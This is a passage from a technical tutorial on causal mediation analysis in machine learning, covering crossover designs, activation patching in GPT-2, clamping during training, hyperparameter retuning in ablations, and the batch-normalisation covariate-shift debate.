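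These populations are deliberately extreme, but milder versions are plausible in machine learning. For example, a method might increase feature diversity mostly on simple images, where a few features are enough for a correct answer. Measuring both links separately for each kind of task would reveal the problem in either table, but researchers can only do this for differences they know about.

Separate experiments can miss or invent a path even when every case is alike, partly because the two experiments may change the mediator over different ranges. In the earlier example, the method raised the number of independent features from 40 to 60, which did not improve accuracy. Researchers could still confirm both links by showing that the method adds features and that accuracy under the method rises as the number of features goes from 5 to 40.

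Another reason is that the mediator may work only when the treatment is present, as in world C, so an experiment that raises M with the treatment off would find no link. In a study described by Spencer and colleagues, researchers asked people with hidden prejudice against Asians to recall occasions when they had acted on it. This made them feel guilty, and those who felt guiltier tried harder to avoid discriminating. Among people who had not done the exercise, guilt was unrelated to discrimination, perhaps because they felt guilty about something else.

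### The parallel design

To measure the indirect effect itself, researchers need experiments whose results can be validly combined. In the parallel design of Imai and colleagues, researchers divide cases at random into two groups. They randomise only the treatment in one group, and both the treatment and the mediator's level in the other. Subtracting the controlled direct effect in the second group from the total effect in the first gives the eliminated effect, as in the four-arm ablation table.

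This design gives the correct indirect effect in the second example above. Suppose the method also adds 4 points directly on every task. The total effect is then 4 − 3 = 1 point, and the effect with M held fixed is 4 points, so the indirect effect is 1 − 4 = −3 points. Researchers who had tested only the separate links would have found that the method helps, that it raises M, and that M helps, and they would have credited M with a gain that it was reducing.

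The subtraction works here because M has the same effect on each task whether the method is on or off. This lack of interaction has to hold for each case, not just on average, so Imai and colleagues suggest running the design separately within groups of similar cases, where opposite interactions are less likely to cancel.

They also worked out what researchers can conclude without assuming that the interaction is absent, when the mediator and outcome each take two values. If only the treatment is randomised, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so researchers can never tell the effect's sign. With the parallel design they sometimes can, but the range usually remains wide.

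### The crossover design

The crossover design avoids the no-interaction assumption by using each case twice. Researchers first run a case with the treatment off and record the value that the mediator takes, M(0). They then run the same case with the treatment on, while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The second run gives the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)). Other cases start with the treatment on and so provide Y(1). The difference between the two averages is the natural indirect effect:

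Natural indirect effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(1, M(0))

This removes the reference interaction, because the mediator takes its own untreated value in each case. It also removes the problem with averages in the two tables, because the mediator's change and its consequence occur in the same case.

When the design is used with people, the first run may change how they respond in the second, for example because they compare the new treatment with the old one. Imai and colleagues therefore have to assume that nothing carries over between runs. They propose a partial check in which some participants do the second run without anyone manipulating the mediator. If the assumption holds, these participants' results should match those of people who received the same treatment in the first run.

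The design also requires a mediator value set by an experimenter to have the same effect as one that arises naturally. In the talk, Imai and colleagues called this the "puppet" assumption, because a good puppeteer convinces the audience that the puppets move by themselves.

### Why trained networks suit the crossover design

Carry-over is not a problem in a trained network because a forward pass, the complete calculation from input to output, leaves the network's weights unchanged. If the calculation includes no random steps, researchers can repeat it on the same input and get the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. They can also record any internal value in one pass and insert it in another. This lets them compute the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)) for each input, whereas with human participants they have to infer it. The remaining doubt is about the puppet assumption, because an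 inserted value can put the network in an internal state that no real input produces.

In activation patching, the treatment is the difference between two inputs, the mediator is the output of one component, and the outcome is some measure of the network's answer. In a much-studied task, a language model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The correct answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. Researchers pair this clean prompt with an altered one, for instance a sentence of the same form with three different names, so that no name repeats. The outcome is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

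To patch one attention head, they need four passes:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the result, Y(1), and the head's output, M(1).
2. Run the altered prompt and record Y(0) and M(0).
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with M(0). This gives Y(1, M(0)).
4. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the head's output with M(1). This gives Y(0, M(1)).

Step 3 replaces a clean value with an altered one, which is called "noising". The difference Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) is the natural indirect effect, which is how much of the normal result would disappear if the head had not responded to the change of prompt. Step 4 restores a clean value in an altered run, which is called "denoising". The difference Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) is the pure indirect effect, which is how much the head's response changes the result on its own.

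Researchers have often treated the two as interchangeable measures of a component's importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that noising gives the denoising result plus the mediated interaction, which is Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0). All four terms come from the passes listed above. (Pearl gives the name "natural indirect effect" to what is here the pure indirect effect, so readers comparing papers should check the formulas.)

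The difference can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs for the name task. Earlier researchers had worked out roughly what many of these heads do. The table shows average effects for four of them, in units of the score difference between the two names.

| Head and its role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
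| L9H9, copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6, copies the correct name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5, helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7, favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first among the 144 heads by pure indirect effect but only twelfth by natural indirect effect. Restoring it in an altered run helps a great deal, while removing its response from a clean run does little harm. L9H6's effect changes sign between the two measures, and its rank falls from second to 142nd.

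L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring its output in an altered run has almost no effect, because its contribution depends on other heads that must also be processing the clean prompt, but removing its response from a clean run does substantial damage. L5H5 therefore resembles the mediator in world C, which helped only when the treatment was on.

Each measure therefore misses a different group of heads. Earlier researchers had identified nine heads that detect repeated names or supply the information needed to detect them. All nine are among the top 26 by natural indirect effect, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by pure indirect effect. Four reserve copying heads show the opposite pattern, ranking between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by natural indirect effect.

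Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction as a finding rather than try to remove it. That seems right for claims about mediation. Researchers cannot tell from a single noising result whether a head produces an effect alone or needs the rest of the network, and the additional pass for denoising takes little compute.

Computing effects for each prompt also shows variation that an average would hide. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had assigned to the task, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompts was larger than its average. So even when 1,000 prompts give a precise estimate of a head's average effect, that average can be a poor predictor of the head's effect on a single prompt.

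### When the interaction vanishes

Interaction arises because information can bypass any component. In language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Patching one head changes that head's contribution to the total, while everything else in the total still comes from the original prompt. If later layers respond nonlinearly to the total, the patched contribution's effect on the answer depends on the rest of the total.

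For example, in a made-up network whose running total is a single number, the head contributes M, the bypass contributes B, and the answer is (M + B)². M and B are both 0 on the altered prompt and both 1 on the clean prompt.

- With both at 0, the answer is 0.
- With only one of them at 1, it is 1.
- With both at 1, it is 4.

The pure indirect effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the natural indirect effect is 4 − 1 = 3, and the interaction is 2. If the clean prompt moved M and B only half as far, to 0.5, the interaction would be 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, a quarter as large.

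Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved the general version. Write δ_M for the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B for the change in the bypass, and H for the average curvature of the later calculation, that is, the matrix of its second derivatives. Then:

Interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

The interaction is zero if changing the prompt does not affect the head or the bypass. It is also zero if the later layers add the two contributions, as linear layers would. Otherwise it tends to grow with the difference between the prompts and with the curvature of the later layers.

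Their measurements fit this account. They ranked the attention heads by each measure and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the altered prompt only changed a word between singular and plural. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on a task about completing a year, such as the end of a war that began in 1732.

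The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. In these cases, a head's importance under noising barely predicts its importance under denoising.

The wording of the altered prompt therefore partly determines which components appear important. Very similar prompts make the two measures agree but can hide components. For example, when the altered prompt only swaps the names, a name is still repeated, so the output of heads that detect repetition changes little.

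Tests on artificial networks can be misleading for a similar reason. Researchers sometimes check their methods on small networks compiled from computer programs, because the correct mechanism is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A method that ignores interaction would pass on most of these networks but could still fail on a real language model.

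### Holding suspected mediators fixed

Patching a single component tests a path from the input through that component to the answer. Researchers may also want to know how the component's effect reaches the answer, for example whether it passes through particular heads in later layers. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) tested such a path in AION-1, a model trained on observations of galaxies.

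They used the model to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. Predictions from brightness measurements alone explained 86.9% of the variation in redshift, and adding images raised this to 93.1%. One attention head in the first of the model's twelve blocks accounted for most of the gain. Setting its output to zero lowered the explained share by 5.2 percentage points overall and by 10.8 points among the dustiest fifth of galaxies.

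To find possible relays, Zhang and colleagues estimated the importance of all 144 heads and then ablated the strongest candidates. Four heads in later blocks passed their threshold. There was good evidence separately for the link from the early head to these later heads and for the link from the later heads to the predictions. Removing the early head's output from a later head's input changed the later head's output by 79% to 105% of its original size, and ablating any of the four made the predictions measurably worse.

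They then measured the path directly in two ways. In path patching, they recalculated one later head as if the early head were missing, while the rest of the network received the early head's normal output. With nothing removed, this reproduced the model's original predictions to within about one part in ten million, so the procedure itself added no noticeable error. Cutting the connection to any one of the four heads did at most 7% as much damage as ablating the early head. For control heads, which the screening had ranked as unimportant, the figure was at most 0.2%.

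Cutting one connection at a time could miss a path that runs through several heads together. For the other test, Zhang and colleagues ablated the early head while holding all four later heads at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The damage could then no longer spread through them. They calculated the share that this prevented:

Mediated fraction = 1 − (loss with the later heads frozen ÷ loss with them free)

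A value of 1 would mean that the four heads transmit the whole effect, and 0 that they transmit none. Among the dustiest galaxies, the fraction was 0.030, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.064. Freezing four control heads instead, chosen because they were unimportant, gave −0.041, which means the damage became slightly larger. This gives a rough idea of how much freezing alone can disturb the result. Even measured from −0.041 instead of 0, the four candidate heads would transmit only about 7% of the effect.

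So both links existed, but very little of the effect passed through them. This is less paradoxical than the invented examples because the later heads had small effects. Ablating the strongest one lowered the explained share by only about 0.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the early head.

The frozen-heads test can miss some of the effect that the later heads transmit. Let X be 1 when the early head is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and let M stand for the outputs of the four later heads. Freezing prevents damage equal to Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the pure indirect effect. If the later heads helped only in combination with the early head's direct contribution, this quantity would be zero even though they transmitted part of the effect. To detect that, researchers would keep the early head intact and give all four later heads the outputs they produce after its ablation. The path-patching test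 works in this direction, but only for one head at a time.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have excluded every relay. The effect could pass through the layers between the attention heads, through many weak connections together, or directly to the output.

### Mediators that develop during training

Claims about training methods are harder to test this way because the mediator is difficult to hold at its untreated value. The treatment is the training method, and each case is a whole training run. Carry-over is still not a problem, since researchers can restart a run from the same random starting point with the same data in the same order.

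Feature diversity, for instance, summarises the combined behaviour of many weights, so researchers cannot overwrite it as they could a single number inside the network. Since it also changes over thousands of training steps, M(0) is its entire course under ordinary training. To obtain Y(1, M(0)), researchers would have to make a network trained with the new method follow that course step by step, while the rest of the network adapted to the interference.

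Patching finished networks does not solve this problem because, like any inference-time ablation, it shows only what the trained network relies on. Patching saved copies from different stages of training is not enough either. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests give causal evidence about each copy but only correlational evidence about learning. A component may grow as performance improves without causing the improvement.

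They developed a method called clamping for intervening during training. At every training step, they set chosen internal values to fixed levels while the rest of the network learns. Earlier attempts to manipulate learning mostly added penalties to the training objective, like the diversity penalty in the running example, which influence internal values less directly.

Singh and colleagues used clamping to study a sudden improvement in small networks with two layers of attention. Each network saw two labelled images and then had to label a third image that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

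The rise coincided with the formation of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier match for the current item and copy what came after it. For this to work, a head in the first layer has to pass information about each image to the label that follows it. A head in the second layer then has to match the new image to the right label and copy that label to the output.

A simple product shows why learning several operations together can look sudden. Suppose the output is a × b × c, all three numbers start near zero, and training pushes the output towards a target t. If the error is ½(t − abc)², the push on a is (t − abc) × bc. This is tiny while b and c are tiny, so none of the three can grow much until the others do. If researchers clamp b and c at their final values, a improves smoothly from the start.

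When Singh and colleagues clamped only the first-layer head's attention to the preceding item, the network still improved suddenly. When they clamped the entire first layer, the improvement took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped the whole matching process, so that the network had to learn only copying, the improvement became smooth. They concluded that the sudden improvement probably comes from the interaction of the first layer, matching and copying.

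They also compared clamping with tests on copies of the network saved during ordinary training. In each copy, they replaced the matching process with a perfect version and measured the remaining error, which should show how well the network could copy at that point. This error also dropped suddenly, whereas under clamping, when copying was the only thing left to learn, it improved smoothly. The tests on saved copies reflected how the other parts of the network had influenced the development of copying.

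One experiment by Singh and colleagues comes close to a test of mediation. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed the sudden improvement. The delay disappeared when they clamped the first layer and copying, so that only matching remained to be learned. When they clamped the first layer and matching instead, more labels made copying much slower to learn. They concluded that a larger number of labels delays the improvement by making copying harder. Increasing the number of image classes slowed matching but not copying.

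This is stronger evidence about learning than ablating the finished network could provide, but it still does not give the natural indirect effect. The clamps imposed ideal values, such as attention directed entirely at the correct label, rather than the values from a run with fewer labels. The part of the effect that disappears under such a clamp is an eliminated effect with the ideal value as its reference level, and it can include interaction as well as mediation.

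Singh and colleagues used ideal values because the effect of borrowing a trained layer depended on which network it came from. They had first tried taking the first layer from a fully trained network and holding it fixed while a new second layer learned. The second layer learned much faster when the borrowed layer came from a network with the same random starting point than when it came from one with a different starting point. Both borrowed layers worked, but each network arranges the information differently, and the new second layer was better suited to the arrangement from its own starting point. Borrowing M(0) from an unrelated run would therefore change this fit as well as the mediator.

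The networks were also tiny, and an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The researchers knew in advance what perfect matching and copying would look like, but nobody can specify the ideal value of feature diversity in the same way.

For a mediator like that, a rough version of the crossover design may still be possible. Researchers could train the baseline, record its diversity throughout training, then train the new method from the same starting point with a penalty that keeps diversity close to the recorded trajectory. That network's accuracy would approximate Y(1, M(0)) if the penalty changed nothing else that affects accuracy.

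## When the intervention changes more than the mediator

A penalty that keeps feature diversity low during training may also slow learning, change how much the network overfits, or let its weights grow. Any of these could lower accuracy even if diversity had no influence on it. The claim that diversity mediates the method's benefit therefore depends on the penalty affecting accuracy only through diversity.

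### The no-side-effects assumption

Imai and colleagues state this requirement formally by adding a label to each outcome that records how the mediator got its value. Let Y(x, m, 0) be the outcome when the mediator reaches m by itself, and Y(x, m, 1) the outcome when an experimenter imposes m. The assumption is:

Y(x, M(x), 0) = Y(x, m, 1) whenever M(x) = m

This equation is the "puppet" assumption of the crossover design. Researchers can drop the label and write Y(x, m) only if the assumption holds.

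Imai and colleagues write that without this assumption, an experiment that manipulates the mediator provides no information about the mechanism. The experiment still measures the effect of the manipulation, such as how the diversity penalty changes accuracy. But a five-point drop in accuracy could come entirely from lower diversity, entirely from side effects, or from a ten-point loss due to lower diversity and a five-point gain from side effects.

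The fourth arm of the ablation table, the baseline with the mediator suppressed, gives some protection. Let s(x) be the change in the outcome that the manipulation causes by routes other than the mediator. The four arms then give:

Measured eliminated effect = true eliminated effect − [s(1) − s(0)]

If the penalty slows learning and lowers the score by five points both with and without the new method, the two side effects cancel when the method's gain with the penalty is compared with its gain without it. The usual three-row table does not allow this correction because it omits the baseline with the penalty. Even four arms are not enough if the method makes training more sensitive to the side effect. Suppose ordinary training converges early, while the new method needs every available step. The penalty might then lower the new method's score by five points without affecting the baseline.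 The eliminated effect would appear to be five points even if diversity were irrelevant.

Based on the formal statement, we can check for side effects by setting the mediator to the value it would have taken anyway. If the new method naturally produces 60 independent features, a penalty that targets 60 should leave accuracy unchanged. If accuracy changes, the penalty has a side effect. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that it has none, because the penalty has little effect on a network that already meets its target. Side effects may appear only when the penalty has to reduce the number of independent features to 5.

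In the brain-stimulation study of the ultimatum game, every volunteer wore the same apparatus and none knew whether they were receiving the magnetic pulses. This prevented their expectations from affecting their answers. But experimenters cannot aim such pulses exactly, so they may also have affected neighbouring regions. Imai and colleagues propose "encouragement" designs, in which experimenters randomly nudge the mediator instead of fixing it. A nudge is less likely to have side effects, but it provides information only about cases where the mediator responds.

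### What counts as a proper intervention

The philosopher James Woodward divides the requirement into four conditions, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. In the notation used here, an intervention I on M can show whether M affects Y if:

1. I alone determines the value of M, overriding its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses M.
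3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses M.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through M to Y.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. Patients who take a useless drug may recover faster because they expect it to work, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the drug does not cause it. Researchers would violate the third condition if they added the diversity penalty only to training runs that were already going badly, because whatever was wrong with those runs would also affect the results.

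An intervention is "fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once, the way a thick finger can press two piano keys. *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be fat-handed and soft. A soft intervention influences its target without fully controlling it. A therapy meant to reduce worry may also improve sleep, and other events in the patient's life will still affect how much they worry. In Eronen's view, researchers do not yet have the conceptual tools to infer causes from such interventions.

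The diversity penalty is soft because the training method and the data still influence diversity, and it is probably fat-handed too. Machine-learning researchers have one advantage over psychologists: they can record almost everything that happens in a training run, so they can look for many of the unintended changes directly.

### What else a training-time ablation can change

Removing a component before training can alter at least six other things that affect the result:

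- The number of parameters. Removing a layer also removes its weights, and the network may do worse simply because it is smaller. The change is sometimes negligible. In the simplified definition given in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a batch-normalisation block adds only two trainable parameters.
- The amount of computation. Training steps become cheaper without a costly component. If both arms train for the same number of steps, the full system gets more computation, but if they train for the same time, the ablated system sees more data.
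- The effective learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a normalisation layer follows, the size of the weights does not affect its output. Doubling the weights then halves the gradient, so under plain gradient descent each step changes their direction only a quarter as much. Removing weight decay lets the weights grow, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.
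- The scale of the gradient. Many training programs shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length. Suppose the limit is 1, the main objective contributes a gradient of length 1, and an extra term contributes one of length 1.7 at right angles to it. The combined length is about 2, so the program halves both contributions. Removing the extra term roughly doubles the influence of the main objective.
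- Regularisation, meaning anything that discourages the network from memorising its training data. A network with few independent features may find it harder to memorise images. The diversity penalty could raise accuracy in this way and hide a real loss from lower diversity.
- The fit of the hyperparameters, which are the settings researchers choose before training. A network with five hidden layers generally needs a different learning rate from one with six, so removing a layer leaves the network with a rate that suited a different design.

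Researchers can match some of these, for example by replacing a layer with a simpler one that has the same number of weights. The fit of the hyperparameters is harder to match.

### The dilemma of retuning

If researchers keep the settings they chose for the full system when they ablate a component, they compare a tuned system with an untuned one. If they retune the ablated system, the two systems differ in their settings as well as in the component.

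Let h₁ be the best settings for the full system and h₀ the best for the ablated system. No settings suit the ablated system better than h₀, so:

Y(full, h₁) − Y(ablated, h₁) ≥ Y(full, h₁) − Y(ablated, h₀)

When researchers tune the settings on the full system, reusing them for the ablated system can only exaggerate the component's contribution. Suppose the full system scores 75, and the ablated system scores 70 with the full system's learning rate and 74 with its own best rate. Then four of the five lost points come from the mismatched learning rate. If researchers instead took the settings from an earlier system without the component, the bias would favour the ablated system.

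Comparisons with and without retuning measure different things, so retuning does not simply correct this error. A component may help partly by making better settings usable. For example, batch normalisation lets networks train at higher learning rates, and only a comparison with retuning includes that benefit. A comparison at fixed settings suits a claim about what the component does under given conditions, while a retuned comparison suits a claim about the best system one can build with it. For a claim about mediation, researchers also have to measure the mediator again after retuning, since a new learning rate may itself change diversity.

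*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) gives practical advice on such comparisons. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, an online version of part of this guide, sorts hyperparameters into three groups according to the purpose of the experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researchers want to measure. Researchers must tune nuisance hyperparameters separately for each scientific setting to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay the same throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

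If an experiment tests the effect of the number of layers, for example, the number of layers is the scientific setting and the learning rate is a nuisance. The activation function, the nonlinear step each unit applies, can be fixed if earlier tests showed that the best choice does not depend on depth. The more strongly a setting interacts with the scientific one, the more harmful it is to fix. The guide treats the learning rate and other optimiser settings as nuisances by default.

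Tuning every nuisance setting can also mislead. With a limited budget, each additional setting makes the search less thorough, and one arm may win because its search happened to find better values. Google recommends checking whether the best value lies near the edge of the range searched, because a better one may then lie outside it. *Benchmarking Optimizers*, a set of lecture notes, explains that gradient descent with momentum becomes ordinary gradient descent when momentum is set to zero. A sufficiently thorough search over the momentum version therefore cannot end with a worse tuning score than the ordinary version, so a worse score means the search was inadequate.

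In the running example, the scientific settings are whether the new method is on and the level at which researchers hold diversity. The learning rate and weight decay are nuisance settings, so each of the four arms needs its own search over them. Researchers should choose the strength of the diversity penalty that produces the intended diversity, because a search for the highest accuracy might weaken the penalty until it stopped suppressing diversity. They should tune the nuisance settings for accuracy at that level of diversity.

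### How much fair tuning can change a result

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-examined published claims that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A speedup of 2 means that AdamW would need twice as much training data to reach the same loss, or prediction error.

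Several of those papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an earlier language model. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser compared with AdamW at the original settings could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.

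Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models of different sizes. For the most thorough searches, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimisers were only about 1.1 times as fast, and this advantage no longer improved results on other benchmarks. The drop from claimed speedups of 2 to at most 1.4 shows the effect of tuning, while the further decline to 1.1 reflects model size. The paper that introduced Soap, one of the new optimisers, had tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

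Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, another alternative. Small departures from the best settings could reverse the ranking.

Careful tuning did not settle every disagreement. In a study from the same period, Semenov and colleagues ranked an optimiser called Mars above another called Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the difference largely to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the other study's most thoroughly tuned experiments used 0.1 million or fewer. They suggest that each group chose batches that suited its hardware. Both rankings may be correct within their own range of batch sizes.

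These experiments measured total effects, not mediation. But many ablation tables report differences much smaller than a factor of two in training speed, and poor tuning could easily account for them.

### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, is a case in which researchers tested a popular mediator by disturbing it directly. During training, a network processes its examples in small batches. For each unit, a batch-normalisation layer takes the values y across the batch, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and rescales the result with two learned numbers, γ and β:

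z = γ × (y − μ)/σ + β

Networks with batch normalisation layers train faster and tolerate a wider range of learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in internal covariate shift. When training updates one layer, the inputs to the next layer change, and the next layer has to adapt. They argued that batch normalisation helps by keeping those inputs stable. In this explanation, batch normalisation is the treatment, the stability of layer inputs is the mediator and training performance is the outcome.

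Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, kept the normalisation but made the inputs unstable again. They trained VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. One network had no normalisation, one had batch normalisation, and one had batch normalisation followed by random noise. At every training step, the noise gave each unit a new random offset and scale, with small variations between images. As a control, they also added the same amount of noise to the network without normalisation.

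| | No added noise | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | Trained fast | Trained almost as fast |
| Without batch normalisation | Trained more slowly | Did not train at all |

The normalised network with added noise had less stable layer inputs than the network without normalisation, yet it trained much better. This comparison makes it unlikely that the noise was too weak to matter.

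This result helps to estimate the natural indirect effect, which requires Y(1, M(0)), the performance of a normalised network whose inputs are as unstable as those of an ordinary network. The noise made the inputs even less stable than that, and performance hardly changed. Unless a smaller disturbance would have done more harm, the natural indirect effect through this kind of stability is close to zero. The eliminated effect is negative, because batch normalisation gave a larger advantage with the noise than without it.

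The experiment does not establish the pure indirect effect, which here means whether stabilising the inputs of an unnormalised network would help it. The control's failure suggests that instability can harm such a network. Another possible reason for the failure is that the same noise was much larger relative to the network's signals, since nothing keeps them at a standard size without normalisation.

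The added noise also may not be the kind of shift that Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind. Total cholesterol, an example in *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* (2022), poses a similar problem. One type of cholesterol protects against heart disease and another promotes it, so an intervention on the total is ambiguous because its effect depends on which type changes. "Instability" may be ambiguous in the same way. The noise changed at random at every step, so the network could learn weights that worked well on average. The shift in the original explanation comes from the network's own updates and may build up in one direction. Later normalisation layers could also remove part of the noise, since they subtract any offset that the whole batch shares.

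The experiment therefore refutes the claim that batch normalisation helps by keeping the mean and variance of layer inputs stable, but it does not rule out every version of the covariate-shift explanation.

Santurkar and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring the shift differently, as the change in a layer's gradient after all the earlier layers had updated. A large change means that the layer's own update was based on outdated information. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as ordinary networks, and often more. In a 25-layer linear network, the ordinary version had almost no shift, while the normalised version's gradients before and after the updates were almost uncorrelated. If batch normalisation does not reduce the shift, it cannot help by reducing it. This evidence does not depend on the no-side-effects assumption, because it involves no manipulation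 of the mediator.

### The replacement explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different mediator, the smoothness of the loss landscape. If the landscape is smooth, the loss and its gradient change gradually as the weights move, so training can safely take larger steps.

They provided good evidence that batch normalisation increases smoothness. Early in training, it made gradients more predictable by nearly two orders of magnitude. They also proved a bound for adding one normalisation layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's values without normalisation, and ĝ the gradient with it. Then:

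‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − two terms that are never negative)

The bound guarantees a smaller gradient when γ is no larger than σ, but not in every network. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* accordingly describes a considerable reduction only "in certain situations".

There is less evidence for the second link, from smoothness to better training. Santurkar and colleagues tried three other normalisation methods that divide by different measures of size. All three smoothed the landscape and trained networks about as well as batch normalisation, even though they made layer inputs shift more than in ordinary networks, which is further evidence against the covariate shift explanation. But all of these methods also control the size of the signals, and that might improve both smoothness and training.

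None of their experiments kept batch normalisation while making the loss landscape as rough as in a network without it, and none smoothed the landscape without normalising. They therefore did not put the smoothness explanation through the kind of test that the covariate shift explanation had failed. Such a test would be hard to run, because almost anything that roughens the landscape would also interfere with learning in other ways.

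Later researchers found another possible mediator in residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to its input, so signals can bypass the block. As *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) recounts, they argued that batch normalisation makes most blocks contribute little at the start of training, so that signals mainly follow short paths, which smooths the landscape. To test this, they removed the normalisation layers and imitated the effect by changing the initial weights or adding a scaling parameter to each block. The networks performed about as well as those with batch normalisation.

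This experiment turns the treatment off and sets the mediator to its treated value, a combination that was not tested for smoothness. The result suggests that short paths are enough to produce much of the benefit in residual networks. This explanation cannot apply to the VGG networks that Santurkar and colleagues used, because those have no connections that bypass a block. Batch normalisation may therefore work through different mediators in different networks.

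### Splitting the treatment

In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) avoid manipulating the mediator. They divide the treatment into parts that act through different paths, so an experimenter can switch each part on or off separately.

One of their examples can be split this way. They imagine a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The drug can harm eyesight if the larvae it kills provoke a strong immune reaction. Researchers decide at random who takes the drug, and participants have access to a clinic that treats this reaction. People outside the trial decide for themselves whether to take the drug and have no such clinic.

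If the treatment is participation in the trial and the mediator is taking the drug, then Y(1, M(0)) is the eyesight of people who have access to the clinic but make their own choice about the drug. Researchers could observe this by opening the clinic to people outside the trial. But people who know about the clinic may be more willing to take the drug, so they would have to decide whether to take it before hearing about the clinic.

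In general, let X_M be the part of the treatment that should act through the mediator, and X_Y the part that should act by other routes. The method requires that:

- switching both parts on reproduces the full treatment, and switching both off reproduces the baseline;
- X_Y does not change M;
- X_M affects Y only by changing M.

The outcome with X_Y on and X_M off is then Y(1, M(0)), and subtracting it from Y(1) gives the natural indirect effect. This helps with a mediator like feature diversity, because researchers do not need to know how to set it to a chosen value. They still need to rule out side effects, but of X_M rather than of an ablation.

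Suppose the new training method in the running example has two ingredients. One is a bonus in the training objective for diverse features, and the other is stronger image augmentation, which means altering the training images by random crops and colour changes. The bonus is X_M and the augmentation is X_Y. With invented figures, the four combinations might give:

| Diversity bonus | Stronger augmentation | Independent features | Accuracy (%) |
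|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 40 | 70 |
| On | On | 60 | 75 |
| Off | On | 40 | 74 |
| On | Off | 60 | 71 |

With only the augmentation on, diversity stays at its ordinary level and accuracy is 74%. The natural indirect effect is therefore 75 − 74 = 1 point, and the other four points of the method's benefit come from augmentation. Removing the bonus returns diversity to 40 features, whereas the penalty forced it down to 5, so the comparison contains no reference interaction.

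The column of feature counts shows whether augmentation changes the mediator. If augmentation alone produced 50 features, it would carry part of the mediated effect, and the subtraction would no longer give the natural indirect effect. Checking that the bonus works only through diversity is harder, because the bonus might also act as a regulariser, for example, and measuring diversity would not reveal that.

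Some treatments cannot be split into parts that each affect one mediator. In *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a statistician imagines a disease caused by a single genetic mutation. A scientist estimates that little of the mutation's effect passes through one protein but a significant part passes through another, and develops a drug that targets the second path. The analysis is useful even though nobody can split the mutation this way. The statistician still credits the splitting approach with giving researchers an account they can test further.

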